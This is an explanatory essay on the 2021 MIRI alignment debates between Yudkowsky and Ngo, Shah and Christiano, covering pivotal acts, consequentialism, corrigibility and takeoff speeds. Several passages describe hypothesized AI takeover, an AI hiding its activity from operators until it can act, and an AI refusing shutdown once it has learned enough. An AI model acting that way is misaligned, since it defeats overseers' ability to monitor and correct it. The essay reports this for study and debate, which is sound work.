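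Yudkowsky told Ngo that events had turned out even further from Hanson's position than his own position was, because systems like GPT-3 were simpler and more general than he had predicted. He recalled arguing to Hanson that humans design cars without having a "Car Design Cortex". 1a3orn searched the book for "car" and "cortex" and could not find the argument. Yudkowsky may still have made it, since the two men also talked in person, but nobody can credit him with it based on the record.

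A reviewer of the post for LessWrong's annual review compared such claims to astrology, in which people write things that readers will later take for correct predictions. The reviewer wrote that a claim may never have been a forecast if people still argue after the events about whether it came true.

Hanson is also hard to predict. 1a3orn put his estimate of AI doom below 1%, and a commenter objected that Hanson had given about 30% for human extinction within a year of human-level AI. *Robin Hanson AI X-Risk Debate* was meant to be the authoritative sequel to the 2008 exchange, and its host prepared by practicing Hanson's side until he could state it as Hanson would. He found that this practice had not fully prepared him for Hanson's answers, because each claim he questioned rested on many other claims and studies.

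## Ngo against Yudkowsky (2021)

Ngo's views started out closer to Yudkowsky's than Hanson's had been, but he hoped people would not have to face the hardest version of the alignment problem, since at some point AIs would be doing most of the work. On 5 September 2021 he therefore suggested a pivotal act in which AI makes progress on alignment faster than humans can. Yudkowsky replied that such an AI would have to write AI code and model human psychology in great detail. He thought having an AI design nanosystems, which are molecular-scale machines, would be less dangerous but still lethally dangerous. He said anyone who could safely get alignment research out of an AI should first use a lower level of alignment technology to carry out some other pivotal act.

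### Theorems without goals

Ngo thought developers might build systems that understand the world much better than people do but are less "agentic", by which he roughly meant lacking large-scale motivations and the ability to pursue them over long periods. Yudkowsky doubted that understanding and agency could be separated so easily. He compared the idea to a system that drives red cars very well but cannot drive blue ones. The tasks have so much in common that training a system to do one also teaches it the other, whether its makers want that or not.

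Ngo asked whether Yudkowsky's model of intelligence ruled out AIs that make dramatic progress in mathematics without killing everyone. He imagined one AI setting theorems and another learning to prove them. He expected that the prover could get far beyond human level without having any goals about the real world. OpenAI's 2020 language model GPT-3 seemed to him to be some evidence for this, since it could do a range of reasoning tasks without being very agentic.

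Yudkowsky did not claim that such an AI was impossible. He told Ngo that "there is very very little which my model of intelligence rules out", and said people could build a superintelligence that thinks 2 + 2 = 5 if they had a textbook from a hundred years in the future. He worried about what they would build first, without the textbook, when a single mistake could kill them. He added that if proving theorems were enough for a pivotal act, building a theorem-prover would immediately become the obvious line of research, although he still wouldn't know how to build one safely.

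Yudkowsky thought that Ngo underestimated the connection between mathematics and other skills. People prove theorems with abilities that their ancestors used to chip stone handaxes and deal with one another. He argued that someone who knew what these tasks share would find it more plausible that an AI's skill at one would spread to the others, so ignorance predictably leads people to underestimate that spread. Ngo answered that ignorance also produces the opposite error, because people who don't know the mechanisms behind human abilities tend to lump them together. Yudkowsky agreed, and said that somebody who had never heard of eyes and ears would be too quick to assume that any sentient being both sees and hears.

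Ngo also gave two reasons why humans may be a poor guide to AI. Human genes cannot pass on what parents have learned, so every child has to learn it again, and evolution therefore favored people who were good at learning new things. Our ancestors also spent their days surviving instead of solving math problems. Yudkowsky accepted both points but said that removing five reasons for something to go wrong doesn't help much if two harder ones remain.

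Yudkowsky then made a more specific concession. If aliens promised to hand over an aligned superintelligence in return for a machine-readable proof of the ABC conjecture, a famous claim in number theory, he thought developers might manage this with a shallow mind. Such a mind would have memorized a vast number of proof patterns and would search very deeply, without understanding mathematics as abstractly as people do. Ngo said he was thinking of a mind that understands mathematics more deeply than humans.

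Yudkowsky partly agreed with Ngo. He said that human mathematicians pursue goals, since they prove smaller theorems on the way to larger ones, and that a machine would need some kind of search program to give it direction. But that program might be powerful without being able to reflect on itself, so it would plausibly be much easier to build a superhuman theorem-prover that wasn't agentic. Reality might turn out otherwise, he said, "but my model of intelligence doesn't mandate that".

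Just before the break he explained why this gave him so little comfort. He expected AIs that learn to do almost anything at a sufficiently superhuman level to generalize to taking over the world, and theorem-proving was a task where this would plausibly happen more slowly. But "all X I can think of that would actually save the world" seemed much more problematic. His case against relying on Ngo's mathematician had come down to this:

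1. The first AIs to become sufficiently superhuman at most difficult tasks will probably also be able to take over the world.
2. An AI that only proves theorems may be an exception.
3. Nobody can carry out a pivotal act just by proving theorems.
4. Without a pivotal act, somebody will eventually build an AI that destroys the world.

Ngo had asked about the link between intelligence and goals, which the first two steps cover. Even if he won that argument for mathematics, it would not weaken Yudkowsky's conclusion, because the last two steps are mostly about technology and politics.

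After the break, they moved from mathematics to science. Yudkowsky said that science is more dangerous because people have to understand and judge the results, because the AI has to form hypotheses about the real world, and because it often has to design experiments, which requires planning to bring about particular effects. Ngo thought these were matters of degree, since an AI could study the results of a particle collider while having very little effect on anything. Yudkowsky granted that an AI that only analyzed data it had played no part in producing might be less dangerous than an active scientist, but again he knew of no pivotal act that needed only that, and he later remarked that he could build Ngo a very safe rock, but a rock could not save the world.

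### The claim that went untested

Near the end of the first session, Ngo objected that the pivotal act framing "builds in doom by default". A modest, safe AI is useless by definition under that framing, no matter how many such AIs people build. Ngo expected early systems to create great wealth and useful scientific advances, and people to take AGI much more seriously as a result. Yudkowsky offered to discuss the framing if it was a crux. Both preferred to stick to one line of discussion, and Ngo agreed to work within the framing for the moment.

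On 8 September Ngo mentioned two possible pivotal acts. AI could monitor every AGI project well enough for the United States and China to work together without either fearing that the other was secretly racing. Or it could supply arguments and demonstrations of the danger that would scare world leaders into slowing down. Yudkowsky thought that monitoring would be either politically impossible or too weak to last once the know-how spread. He thought the second idea amounted to superhuman manipulation, which was about the worst thing to try to align. Ngo had predicted that Yudkowsky would find his suggestions inadequate. He did not pursue them because he thought both men were better at discussing minds than geopolitics.

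Yudkowsky also withheld part of his case. His standard example of a pivotal act is to build self-replicating nanosystems that melt all the world's GPUs, the chips that AI runs on. He said that what he actually had in mind was easier to align but also too politically unacceptable to name, so readers cannot compare it with Ngo's suggestions. His claim that no milder act would work rests largely on his not having thought of one.

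Most of the second session was about plans. Ngo asked why an AI that only writes plans for people to read should be dangerous. Yudkowsky replied that the danger lies in the work rather than in how the AI does it, because a plan good enough to save the world has to steer events toward a particular outcome, whoever carries it out. Ngo then imagined a planner that only solves hypothetical problems. Yudkowsky agreed that this design was coherent and might be somewhat safer, but said the planner would become dangerous as soon as somebody gave it the real situation. Ngo also asked if training could make a system spend 99% of its time on the problem and only 1% on manipulating people. Yudkowsky answered that a system designing nanosystems would be lethal if it spent even 1% of its time thinking about how to kill its operators.

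Ngo asked how designing nanotechnology differs from what AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, already does. Yudkowsky saw a possible crux in this question. He said that if designing nanotechnology required nothing different in kind, people could perhaps do it safely with an AlphaFold 3. He didn't believe this, but he called a specialist nanoengineering AI that never learns about humans one of the more plausible "miracles" that anyone could specify in advance.

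In their next conversation it turned out that Ngo had taken "miracle" to mean an event of negligible probability. Yudkowsky said such events are not much use in plans. When Ngo pressed him for a number, Yudkowsky put the chance that a miracle would save us below 10%, largely because people seem unprepared to take advantage of one. Ngo then said he was "significantly less confident about how much we actually disagree", at least about how AI thinks.

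Yudkowsky did not have to retreat over the theorem-prover, so it is not a hidden weakness in his argument. Before Ngo brought up mathematics, Yudkowsky had already said he was describing the kinds of intelligence that present research is likely to discover, and he granted the possibility within about two minutes. His claim that only a pivotal act can save the world was more vulnerable, but Ngo agreed to set that question aside, so nobody can say how well Yudkowsky would have defended it.

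### The demand for advance predictions

In the next conversation, recorded in their second log, Ngo returned to his complaint that Yudkowsky trusts one abstract idea too much. Yudkowsky's idea of consequentialism has a formal version called expected utility. An agent that maximizes expected utility picks the action *a* with the highest sum of *p*(*o*|*a*)*u*(*o*) over all possible outcomes, where *u*(*o*) is the value of outcome *o* and *p*(*o*|*a*) is its probability given action *a*.

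Yudkowsky argues that training pushes capable minds toward acting as if they did this calculation, because it removes self-defeating behavior. He does not think they do the calculation explicitly. His example is someone who pays five apples for a thing on Monday, sells it for two oranges on Tuesday, and trades the oranges for four apples, losing an apple for nothing. Several mathematical theorems connect avoiding such losses with having consistent values and probabilities, and he knows of no other structure that so many theorems support.

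Ngo asked which successful predictions people had made with the theory. Yudkowsky first offered the Apollo program, since creatures that evolution had shaped for the savanna went on to reach the Moon. Ngo repeated that he wanted predictions. Yudkowsky said there are few new ones, because people had already made the same predictions on shallower grounds, and illustrated this with a short dialogue. An evolutionary psychologist predicts that humans will enjoy activities associated with reproduction. Simplicio, a name Yudkowsky borrows from Galileo for his invented skeptics, objects that he doesn't enjoy dressing up for dates. The psychologist says the theory is about orgasms. Simplicio replies that everybody knew that already, so it isn't an advance prediction, meaning one derived from the theory before the fact is known.

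Ngo agreed with Yudkowsky that most of expected utility theory's predictions would not be new and that fitting known facts is important evidence. But people have also used evolutionary theory to make novel predictions, and he thought expected utility should have produced some too if it was as deep as Yudkowsky claimed. Simplicio is easy to answer because he dismisses good evidence for being obvious, whereas Ngo accepted the evidence and questioned how much confidence it could support.

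Ngo worried that when a theory seems to fit the known facts neatly, it is very easy to overestimate how strongly they support it, a mistake that people smarter than either he or Yudkowsky had made. He thought that making predictions that could fail was almost the only reliable protection. Yudkowsky objected that only someone who derives a theory's predictions incorrectly can make it fit anything. Ngo answered that they disagreed about whether Yudkowsky had derived them correctly.

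Yudkowsky replied in part that Ngo imagined the theory as more complicated than it is. According to the theory, people want some things more than others, think some events more likely than others, and combine the two when they choose. If a regulation stops somebody from making money in one way, the theory predicts that they will look for another. Yudkowsky asked what a theory so simple could predict that no other theory would. He also pointed out that we have only two major examples of general optimization to learn from, natural selection and humans, and that we have already seen what both did. He said that people who refuse out of modesty to reason from these examples will use some other theory without admitting it.

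Yudkowsky added that superforecasters, people with unusually good forecasting records, make well-calibrated predictions about politics, often without a clearly stated theory, even though politics is murkier than this subject. So he saw the lack of advance predictions as a reason for less confidence, but not as a reason to give up. If the question had been about thermodynamics, he would have told Ngo that he was describing a perpetual motion machine, and the debate would have ended there.

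Ngo thought that having only two examples made the problem worse, because a theory that claims to describe intelligent agents had not produced a successful new prediction about the agents we can observe. He denied that he was recommending helplessness. He thought Yudkowsky was ignoring a large warning sign and denying that it was one.

Ngo and Yudkowsky continued the argument in public comments, which Bensinger quoted at the start of the log of Shah and Yudkowsky's discussion. When Yudkowsky had asked for a novel prediction made by probability theory, Ngo had named applications of the central limit theorem, which says roughly that the sum of many independent quantities tends to follow a bell curve. Yudkowsky argued that Ngo was confusing two kinds of idea. Newton's theory of gravity is a claim about the world, and it led astronomers to Neptune, whereas probability theory and calculus are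 tools for organizing claims. Nobody would have asked Newton to show that calculus had already produced something valuable. Yudkowsky thought Ngo should ask instead how we know that real AI will end up close to the abstraction.

Ngo replied that he first had to find out if the abstraction made sense, and that Yudkowsky had not managed to convey it. He compared being told that something was a prediction of consequentialism to hearing from the investor George Soros that something was a prediction of "reflexivity", Soros's own theory. Ngo thought a full explanation would be best, but since that was so difficult, he had asked for impressive predictions instead, much as one might ask someone to bet, to tell "crisp abstractions from evocative metaphors".

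Yudkowsky's best counterattack came later in the September conversation, when Ngo asked what he thought of Christiano's essay on takeoff speeds. Yudkowsky asked whether Ngo had thought to ask what detailed predictions the essay's theories had made. He said much of the essay explains why those theories shouldn't have to fit even the known facts about human evolution. He suspected that people make this kind of criticism very selectively. Ngo didn't reply to the charge before the session ended, but he applied the standard to himself in a later written statement of his views. He said that his account of deep learning "loses points for being post-hoc", because he had been closer to Yudkowsky's position before the GPT models appeared.

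This objection probably counts as a hidden weakness. Yudkowsky conceded that the theory had no record of impressive advance predictions, and said he would love to have some but would "also like ten billion dollars". He disputed how much this mattered, but in the quoted exchange he did not explain how an outsider could tell his abstraction from a metaphor. It is less certain that the weakness was hidden, because Yudkowsky said he had covered the subject in the Sequences, his long series of early blog posts on reasoning. If one of his characters there had granted the obvious predictions and still asked for new ones, the weakness would not be new. Simplicio, at least, makes only the cruder complaint. The objection is a reason to be less confident in Yudkowsky's pessimism than he is, though it does not show that the theory is false.

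### Stating the other person's view

Simplicio was a poor fit for Ngo, and more generally each man struggled to say what the other believed. On 5 September Ngo asked Yudkowsky to summarize his position. Yudkowsky was not sure he could do so "in a non-straw way", because he couldn't see why anyone would think theorem-proving told us much about solving alignment. Ngo explained that he had been thinking of scientific problems in general and had started with theorems as a clearer case. Yudkowsky considered science much thornier than mathematics, and he asked Ngo to predict why. Ngo correctly named one reason, the need for humans to judge the results, and came close on a second.

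Later that month, after the argument about advance predictions, Soares suggested that Ngo and Yudkowsky paraphrase each other. Yudkowsky expected more trouble with this than usual, because he found "epistemic helplessness" painful to type out. A few minutes earlier, Ngo had denied recommending helplessness. Ngo and Yudkowsky both preferred to move on, and Soares offered to attempt the paraphrases in his own notes.

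Ngo often paraphrased Yudkowsky, and Yudkowsky often objected. After the second session, Yudkowsky complained that Ngo kept treating whatever he had said a sentence about as the "Key Thing". He linked this to a wider failure among effective altruists to pass MIRI's "ITT" (ideological Turing test), which means stating MIRI's views so well that MIRI would accept the statement as its own. He offered two explanations that he called uncharitable. He suggested that people may find it comfortable to think of MIRI as a group of weirdos obsessed with some concept, and that they may find it flattering to think the other side overrates an idea when it is only explaining a point they are stuck on.

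Ngo reasonably answered that he had stressed a thought experiment about a machine that selects futures because Yudkowsky had said a similar time-travel story finally made him understand optimization. Ngo said he had stressed consequentialism because it kept coming up, and he asked what role it played if it wasn't central.

In his preface to the published log, dated 6 November, Yudkowsky asked readers to write "Eliezer replied that" instead of "Eliezer's main reply is", because the first wording reports what he said and the second guesses at what he thinks. He explained that people find different points obvious and get stuck on different ones, so the conversation changes drastically with the listener. He wrote that "later stumbles in attempts to summarize this dialogue" had prompted the request.

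One of these was probably Shah's newsletter draft, which he had emailed to both men the same day for them to check. The draft gave a rough summary of Yudkowsky's "main argument", and Yudkowsky asked him to change this phrase to "His argument in the dialogue with Richard Ngo". Shah agreed but thought readers needed to know the argument's purpose. He asked whether it was one of several independent reasons for pessimism, the main reason with emphases chosen for Ngo, or something Yudkowsky hardly thought about. The question was fair, because if a critic refutes one point, readers need to know how much of the conclusion depended on it, and they can't learn that from a log of answers tailored to one listener.

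Yudkowsky's other corrections were substantive. Shah had written that we should expect catastrophe unless we find a way to constrain the goals toward which plans are aimed. Yudkowsky wanted "by default" in place of the "unless" clause, because he did not want to rule out other solutions. Shah had also written that Yudkowsky found it "plausible", though unlikely, that narrow AI could do better alignment research than humans. Yudkowsky said it was not plausible at all, and compared asking for safely weak systems that do world-saving work to asking for water that isn't wet.

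Shah had taken the word from Yudkowsky's remark about plausible miracles. But that remark was about an AI that designs nanosystems, and Yudkowsky had said from the start that alignment research was more dangerous than that. His concession about nanosystems had been treated as a concession about alignment research.

Ngo also corrected Shah's summary. He disliked the term "narrow AI" because he was talking about any system without world-destroying levels of intelligence and agency, including some quite general ones. He also rejected a sentence implying that he thought narrow AI could save the world but not destroy it, because he thought plenty of people would be willing to use such systems destructively. Shah was careful, knew the field, and had the full text, but he still misdescribed both Ngo and Yudkowsky, which suggests how much a reader can lose by relying on a summary of such debates.

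Readers of the second log had the same problem. One asked for a short version and got a summary that its writer called comically oversimplified. The reader wanted something shorter still, and was told in one sentence that the two men disagree about how hard alignment is and try to resolve this by discussing things that might underlie the disagreement.

### Ngo's own case

On 25 September Ngo said that AIs had beaten people at chess, Go and StarCraft without coming close to general intelligence. He expected this pattern to continue until AIs were superhuman at proving theorems, programming, many other white-collar jobs and many kinds of scientific research, and said Yudkowsky seemed not to expect this. Yudkowsky replied that he was "pretty fine" with something proving the Riemann Hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem in mathematics, before the world ends, but he objected to the idea of an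 AI designing nanomachinery before then. Nearly three weeks after their first session, Ngo still had not understood how much Yudkowsky would concede about mathematics.

Ngo and Yudkowsky disagreed mainly about what separates pattern-matching from general intelligence. Ngo saw a continuous spectrum, because a system that memorizes more and more patterns eventually has to understand them more abstractly. He expected Yudkowsky to cite humans as evidence of a sharp change. Ngo thought a major change in the underlying way of thinking was unlikely, because humans and chimpanzees have very similar brains and separated fairly recently. He attributed the gap between them to humans' bigger brains, small adaptations of motivation and attention that help humans learn from each other, and a rich culture to learn from. AIs train on the products of human culture from the beginning, so he did not expect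 them to make a similar leap by acquiring it later.

Ngo concluded that an AI trained only to answer questions, even at human level, might find acting in the real world nearly as hard as chimpanzees find science, because nobody had trained it to apply its intelligence there. Beth Barnes, another participant, doubted the comparison because predicting the world and influencing it seemed to her much more alike than living among chimpanzees and doing science. Yudkowsky, repeating his earlier reply about theorems, asked what restricted set of questions would be enough to save the world without giving the AI dangerously general abilities.

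Ngo also compared his argument to the one Yudkowsky had used against Kurzweil. Yudkowsky had examined the causes behind Moore's Law and reached a different forecast, and Ngo claimed to have done the same with the chimpanzee gap. Yudkowsky denied that he was merely extrapolating. He said he had a more detailed picture but would not publish a list of what current systems lack just to win the debate, because a correct list would help people build AGI. Ngo apologized for the wrong inference and asked how they could get past this without spreading dangerous information. No answer follows in the log. Yudkowsky may have had a good reason to withhold the details, but readers cannot judge his evidence without them.

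In the statement, Ngo also discussed the geopolitics he had avoided in the chats. He guessed, in what he called wild speculation, that the United States and China could keep every other country from leading in AI with about as much effort as it took to ban chemical and biological weapons. Yudkowsky thought this would take an effort closer to the First World War, including threats of force against former allies, because AI is profitable and chemical weapons were not. Shulman agreed that an AI ban would be much harder than the chemical weapons ban, but pointed out that a single supply chain makes the most advanced chips, which persuaded Yudkowsky somewhat. Ngo decided that he had been too optimistic about governance, though he found the arguments about consequentialism less convincing than he had expected.

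### Where Shah disagreed

Shah's own conversation with Yudkowsky began on 6 November. Shah agreed that high-impact plans require consequentialist reasoning and that people will end up building AIs that produce such plans. But he thought these plans might well aim at something good enough to avoid catastrophe, even if developers put little effort into alignment.

Yudkowsky asked Shah how, concretely, a safely narrow AI could help with alignment research. Shah suggested AI assistants that label the parts of a neural network in words people can understand, or that search for inputs on which another AI behaves badly. He predicted that Yudkowsky would find this either too weak to matter or unsafe. Yudkowsky said such techniques had always been part of the plan, but he did not expect them to be enough. He said better tools for looking inside an AI might reveal that it was planning to kill us, but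 not give us any way to stop it from planning that.

They then considered an AI that learns good behavior from human ratings in situations where it is too weak to do harm. Yudkowsky expected its problem-solving to carry over to dangerous situations but its "corrigibility" to fail, his word for the properties that would keep an AI from wanting to kill you after you had built it slightly wrong, such as a willingness to let you shut it down. Soares had explained why with an analogy. A laser that reaches a distant target must correct for fog and mirrors, and a plan that reaches its goal must likewise correct for people who try to stop or redirect the AI. Shah saw no strong reason for the training to succeed or to fail, and he wanted to know why Yudkowsky was so confident.

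Shah cited cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) as evidence that an AI could accept guidance and still plan effectively. In CIRL, the AI tries to satisfy human preferences that it has to learn by observing people. Such an AI would ask questions and avoid irreversible actions while it was unsure. Yudkowsky objected that it would stop listening once it had learned enough, and that it would probably settle on the wrong goal because nobody knows how to specify the link between what people do and what they want. Shah agreed that the AI would eventually refuse to be shut down, and said he was not proposing CIRL as a solution.

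Ngo sided with Yudkowsky on this point. He noted that AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft-playing AI, also sends scouts to gather information and acts carefully when uncertain, but does so to win. Ngo argued that unless Shah could say how to aim his AI at goodness, its careful behavior did not show that it was pursuing goodness.

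## Christiano against Yudkowsky (2021)

Ngo and Shah had questioned how much Yudkowsky could know about how capable AIs will think. Christiano thought Yudkowsky was wrong about how suddenly such AIs would arrive, and had argued this in his 2018 essay "Takeoff Speeds". When a LessWrong user asked for replies in *Any rebuttals of Christiano and AI Impacts on takeoff speeds*, someone at MIRI wrote that its staff were the most prominent believers in a fast takeoff but had not had time to write a thorough response.

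At Ngo's request, Yudkowsky responded to the essay on 14 September 2021, typing comments into the Discord chat for more than four and a half hours as he worked through it. A little past halfway, he wrote lines for a character called Simplicio, who speaks for the essay. Christiano joined the chat at 22:15, so the log, Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), contains both the invented opponent and Christiano himself.

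Takeoff speed affects what people should work on now. *MIRI conversations technology forecasting and gradualism* explains that if takeoff is fast, the danger will not look more obvious later than it does today, so people should concentrate on the hard technical problems. If takeoff is slow, the situation will look very different later, and building up governance and institutions matters more.

### A four-year doubling

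Christiano defined slow takeoff by the growth of the world economy. He predicted that world output would double over a complete four-year period before the first one-year period in which it doubled. In his Astral Codex Ten post on the debate, Scott Alexander put the current doubling time at about 25 years, so even a four-year doubling would be extraordinary. Christiano gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

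The two doublings could come close together. A reply under *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast*, apparently by Christiano himself, imagines AIs that can fully replace human workers and whose output triples every year. If people go on producing 100 units a year, the numbers look like this:

| Year | AI output | Total output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | 101 |
| 2 | 3.7 | 104 |
| 3 | 11 | 111 |
| 4 | 33 | 133 |
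| 5 | 100 | 200 |
| 6 | 300 | 400 |

The first one-year doubling is from year 5 to year 6. Over the four years before it, output rises from 101 to 200, and a little growth in what people produce would complete a doubling. If AI output grew tenfold a year instead, the economy would grow by only about an eighth in the four years before its first one-year doubling, and the takeoff would count as fast. The post objects that it is hard to draw a plausible picture in which AI shows up in economic output well before it becomes superintelligent. The table partly supports this, since total output rises little before year 4.

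Christiano expected the slower doubling mainly because weaker AI would already be profitable. He argued that if a company could raise some sum to train an AI that could take over the world, it would almost certainly have been worthwhile for somebody to raise half as much six months earlier and train a weaker AI that could transform the world, because the profits would have been enormous. By this argument, weaker versions of a valuable technology get built and sold first.

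Christiano applied the same reasoning to recursive self-improvement, arguing that an AI that is mediocre at improving AI will come before one that is great at it. In the chat he asked Yudkowsky to imagine the first system that lets people and AIs together make progress twice as fast as people could alone. It might take another six months to double the speed again, and then three. If AI systems become twice as good every 12 months while people do the research, and the next two doublings take 6 and 3 months, the systems are eight times as good after 21 months. If each doubling kept taking half as long as the one before, the total time would never exceed 24 months, so the systems would in theory improve without limit within two years.

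Christiano therefore expected an explosion too, but he objected to the idea that it could begin without progress speeding up first. Progress made by AIs alone is now extremely slow but getting faster, and he expected it to overtake human research when both were producing perhaps one doubling a year. He asked why AI should overtake people only when it could double its abilities in ten seconds.

### The neutron example

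Yudkowsky answered the sentence about mediocre self-improvers with "Oh, come on." He pointed to the neutron multiplication factor, the number of neutrons in one generation of a nuclear chain reaction divided by the number in the generation before. If the factor is *k*, one neutron becomes on average *k*^*n* neutrons after *n* generations. In a pile of uranium with a factor of 0.999, the reaction dies out, and almost nothing is left after 10,000 generations. In a nearly identical pile with a factor of 1.001, one neutron becomes about 22,000 in the same number of generations, and the pile explodes unless somebody stops the reaction.

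Yudkowsky had described a similar threshold for self-improving AI to Hanson in 2008, one that an AI could cross without any jump in its design. He noted that people took 10,000 years to go from being mediocre at improving their own thinking to being barely able to build AI. That is a very short time in evolution, and he thought the corresponding delay for AI would be about a month, or possibly an hour.

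The example shows that a smooth change in a design can have abrupt results, but how abrupt depends on how long a generation lasts. At a factor of 1.001, the number of neutrons doubles about every 693 generations, which is very quick in a bomb because its generations are short. At that rate, an AI that needed an hour for each round of self-improvement would double its abilities in about four weeks, and one that needed a month would take 58 years. If the rounds are long, an AI just over the threshold will improve slowly at first, much as Christiano expected.

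Alexander also doubted the comparison, because he could find nothing in AI that corresponds to the loss of neutrons. He thought any AI that can keep finding improvements is therefore already over the threshold, and only its speed is in question. He expected that AI could do part of the research before it could do all of it, just as interns in some laboratories, he guessed, do much of the work but need a brilliant professor for certain problems. Yudkowsky has to assume that better technology adds almost nothing for a long time and then produces superintelligence, and Alexander saw no particular evidence for that.

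Yudkowsky's other argument was that having most of a technology does not give you most of its effects. Nobody created a cryptocurrency a year before Bitcoin with 95% of its ideas and a tenth of its transactions. He also argued that an AI able to hide 95% of its activity from its operators would wait, to avoid getting caught, while one that could hide everything would act. The two might be nearly equal in ability, but people would see only the second one do anything, and by then it would be too late.

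Yudkowsky's favorite example was the gap between chimpanzees and humans. Christiano had argued in the essay that evolution never selected chimpanzees for skill at science or technology, so a small change could make their descendants much better at both. AI developers, he argued, will try to make their systems useful at every stage, so they will not miss such easy gains. Alexander compared the chimpanzee case to a company that makes excellent products but forgets to hire any salespeople. Its sales will jump when it hires some, but companies that care about profit don't forget. Yudkowsky replied that whatever evolution was selecting for, it showed that a modest change to a chimpanzee-like brain can produce something far more general. He thought AI researchers could stumble on such a change too.

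### Invented opponents on both sides

Yudkowsky began his comments by accusing Christiano of arguing with an imagined opponent. Christiano's essay had said that in a fast takeoff, growth goes from 3% a year to 3,000% without stopping at 30%. Yudkowsky's forecast was that growth stays at about 5% and then everybody falls over dead. Christiano had also tried to find common ground by saying that a slow takeoff means AI has a larger impact sooner. Yudkowsky called this a nice try at reconciliation with "the imagined Other", but said it is true only if both sides expect superintelligence at the same date. He said people who believe in a slow takeoff usually expect superintelligence later than he does, so they also expect AI to change the world later.

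Yudkowsky's complaint was fair about his own view. But Christiano was answering arguments from several people, and some of them may have held the view that Yudkowsky rejected. One section of Christiano's essay is about whether AGI will arrive as a side effect of other work, which Yudkowsky said he had never expected.

Two hours and 45 minutes into his comments, Yudkowsky also invented an opponent, Simplicio. A character called "Me" asks what happens if somebody assembles the pieces of general intelligence and the result improves rapidly when given more chips. Simplicio asks whether somebody might, five years earlier, build a different AI that is general enough to have a big economic impact but not to improve itself. Businesses would adopt it everywhere within a year, and it would double the world economy over the next four years. "Me" asks what kind of AI this would be and why anyone should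 consider such an oddly specific scenario. Simplicio answers that anyone who can build something with an enormous impact should be able to have a huge impact by building most of its parts. "Most technologies are like this," he says, adding that he has considered the exceptions and concluded that they don't apply.

"Me" asks for a concrete picture of how this could happen, and the dialogue stops. Yudkowsky said that any reply he wrote for Simplicio would be unrealistic, because people who hold this view never give a concrete picture. He then gave one himself, in which somebody uses a language model to persuade voters on Twitter to support open borders and more housing, and said that everyone still dies afterwards. About forty minutes later, he reached another argument in the essay and admitted that he could not pass its author's ideological Turing test, the same test he said effective altruists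 failed when they described MIRI.

### Simplicio and Christiano

Christiano did say some of what Simplicio says. The next week, in a recorded follow-up with Cotra and Yudkowsky, he said he expected AI to be like computers, airplanes, trains, solar panels "or basically anything else", and described Yudkowsky as expecting it to be like nuclear weapons.

Unlike Simplicio, Christiano had a reason for dismissing the exceptions. He thought that big jumps happen in fields where few people have invested much. Go programs had mostly been written by individuals or small groups before a large company spent far more to build AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat a Go champion in 2016. He expected the same company to have a much harder time jumping ahead of an industry that had spent trillions of dollars on AI. The Manhattan Project was the closest precedent he could see for what Yudkowsky expected,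 but he pointed out that even then, the United States already accounted for roughly 35% of the world's spending on munitions, and the project took years and tens of billions of dollars.

Simplicio also describes a different kind of AI from the one Christiano expected. His system must be unable to improve itself or help with AI research, which "Me" understandably finds contrived. Christiano expected the economically important systems to work on AI research too, and thought growth would speed up because of this, so he didn't need to explain why a powerful AI would not contribute to AI research for five years.

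Christiano also described a concrete scenario, which Yudkowsky could have found implausible but could no longer say was missing. When asked for his ten-year predictions, Christiano described bad coding assistants followed by slightly less bad ones that would speed up programming very significantly before the end. He imagined companies spending hundreds of billions of dollars on automating AI research, a huge expansion of chip manufacturing, and investors driving AI companies to extreme valuations. The following week he added robot cars and trucks everywhere, half as many people in warehouses, and software in place of most of the brokers who negotiate shipping.

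The day after the first conversation, Yudkowsky wrote a better objection than any he had put to Simplicio. The investor Peter Thiel says that innovators have to believe in secrets, meaning things that people could know but mostly don't. Yudkowsky thought Christiano was assuming that AGI would involve no such secrets, so everyone would know the path to it and nobody could spend a billion dollars on that path before somebody else had spent a hundred million. Yudkowsky said technology on Earth doesn't usually develop like that. He gave the Wright brothers as an example, since the money spent on transportation in their day was not spent on anything like their airplane.

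Christiano answered that the Wrights' airplane had to become much better before it mattered, and that by then airplanes were an industry. They were still discussing what the brothers had known in another log on 23 September. After nine days of argument, Yudkowsky had a better Simplicio, and he predicted what Christiano would say: the brothers might have had a secret, but only because very few people were in the business and an early airplane was worth almost nothing. Ajeya Cotra, who had joined the discussion, agreed. Christiano mostly added that making something valuable generally takes a lot of knowledge, and the brothers had only a bit.

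### The demand for a bet

Yudkowsky wrote that people who accept arguments like those in the essay are the ones who got "caught flatfooted" by AlphaGo, GPT-3 and AlphaFold 2. Less than an hour later, Christiano wrote in his first message that he thought predictions based on Yudkowsky's views would have been much more wrong than right for 2015 to 2020, and he offered to bet about 2025. Later that evening, Christiano said that anyone who wants to claim that events proved him right and surprised others has to say something in advance about what he expects.

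They first considered betting on Codex, OpenAI's system for writing code, which was then new. Christiano expected its income to climb quickly to a level below $10 million a year and then double annually. Yudkowsky said he might take the bet on "literally anything else but that", but added that he had no right to be very surprised if Codex stagnated for five years or if lots of programmers adopted it within two. He also worried that competition could keep earnings low no matter how useful the product was. Only a big upward jump in income would have distinguished their forecasts, and Yudkowsky wasn't predicting one.

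Christiano also predicted that Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used for AI, would lose ground relative to other companies that benefit from AI, because competitors would reduce its profit margin. He volunteered that he had made the same bet the year before and lost. Yudkowsky had no opposing forecast, but he thought that even if he hadn't bet against a prediction, it should impress people if it beat the stock market.

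The most promising candidate for a bet was world economic growth of 10% in a single year before any catastrophe. Christiano thought this very likely. Yudkowsky wanted to exclude a rebound from a pandemic, and said that such growth was possible under his model but would look much more like Christiano's prediction coming true. Yudkowsky also couldn't collect on the bet if he was right, because nobody would be left to pay him.

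This difficulty came from a view that Simplicio had never brought out. Yudkowsky did not expect even very capable AI to have much economic effect, because governments and institutions would get in the way. He said that companies could already design a vaccine in a day but would then need years to get permission to sell it. Similarly, a company about to end the world might have the technology for a truly self-driving car but still be years from getting it approved. Christiano replied that much of the economy is less restricted, including factories, solar panels, robots and computer hardware, and that it was unlikely that every country would refuse to build things.

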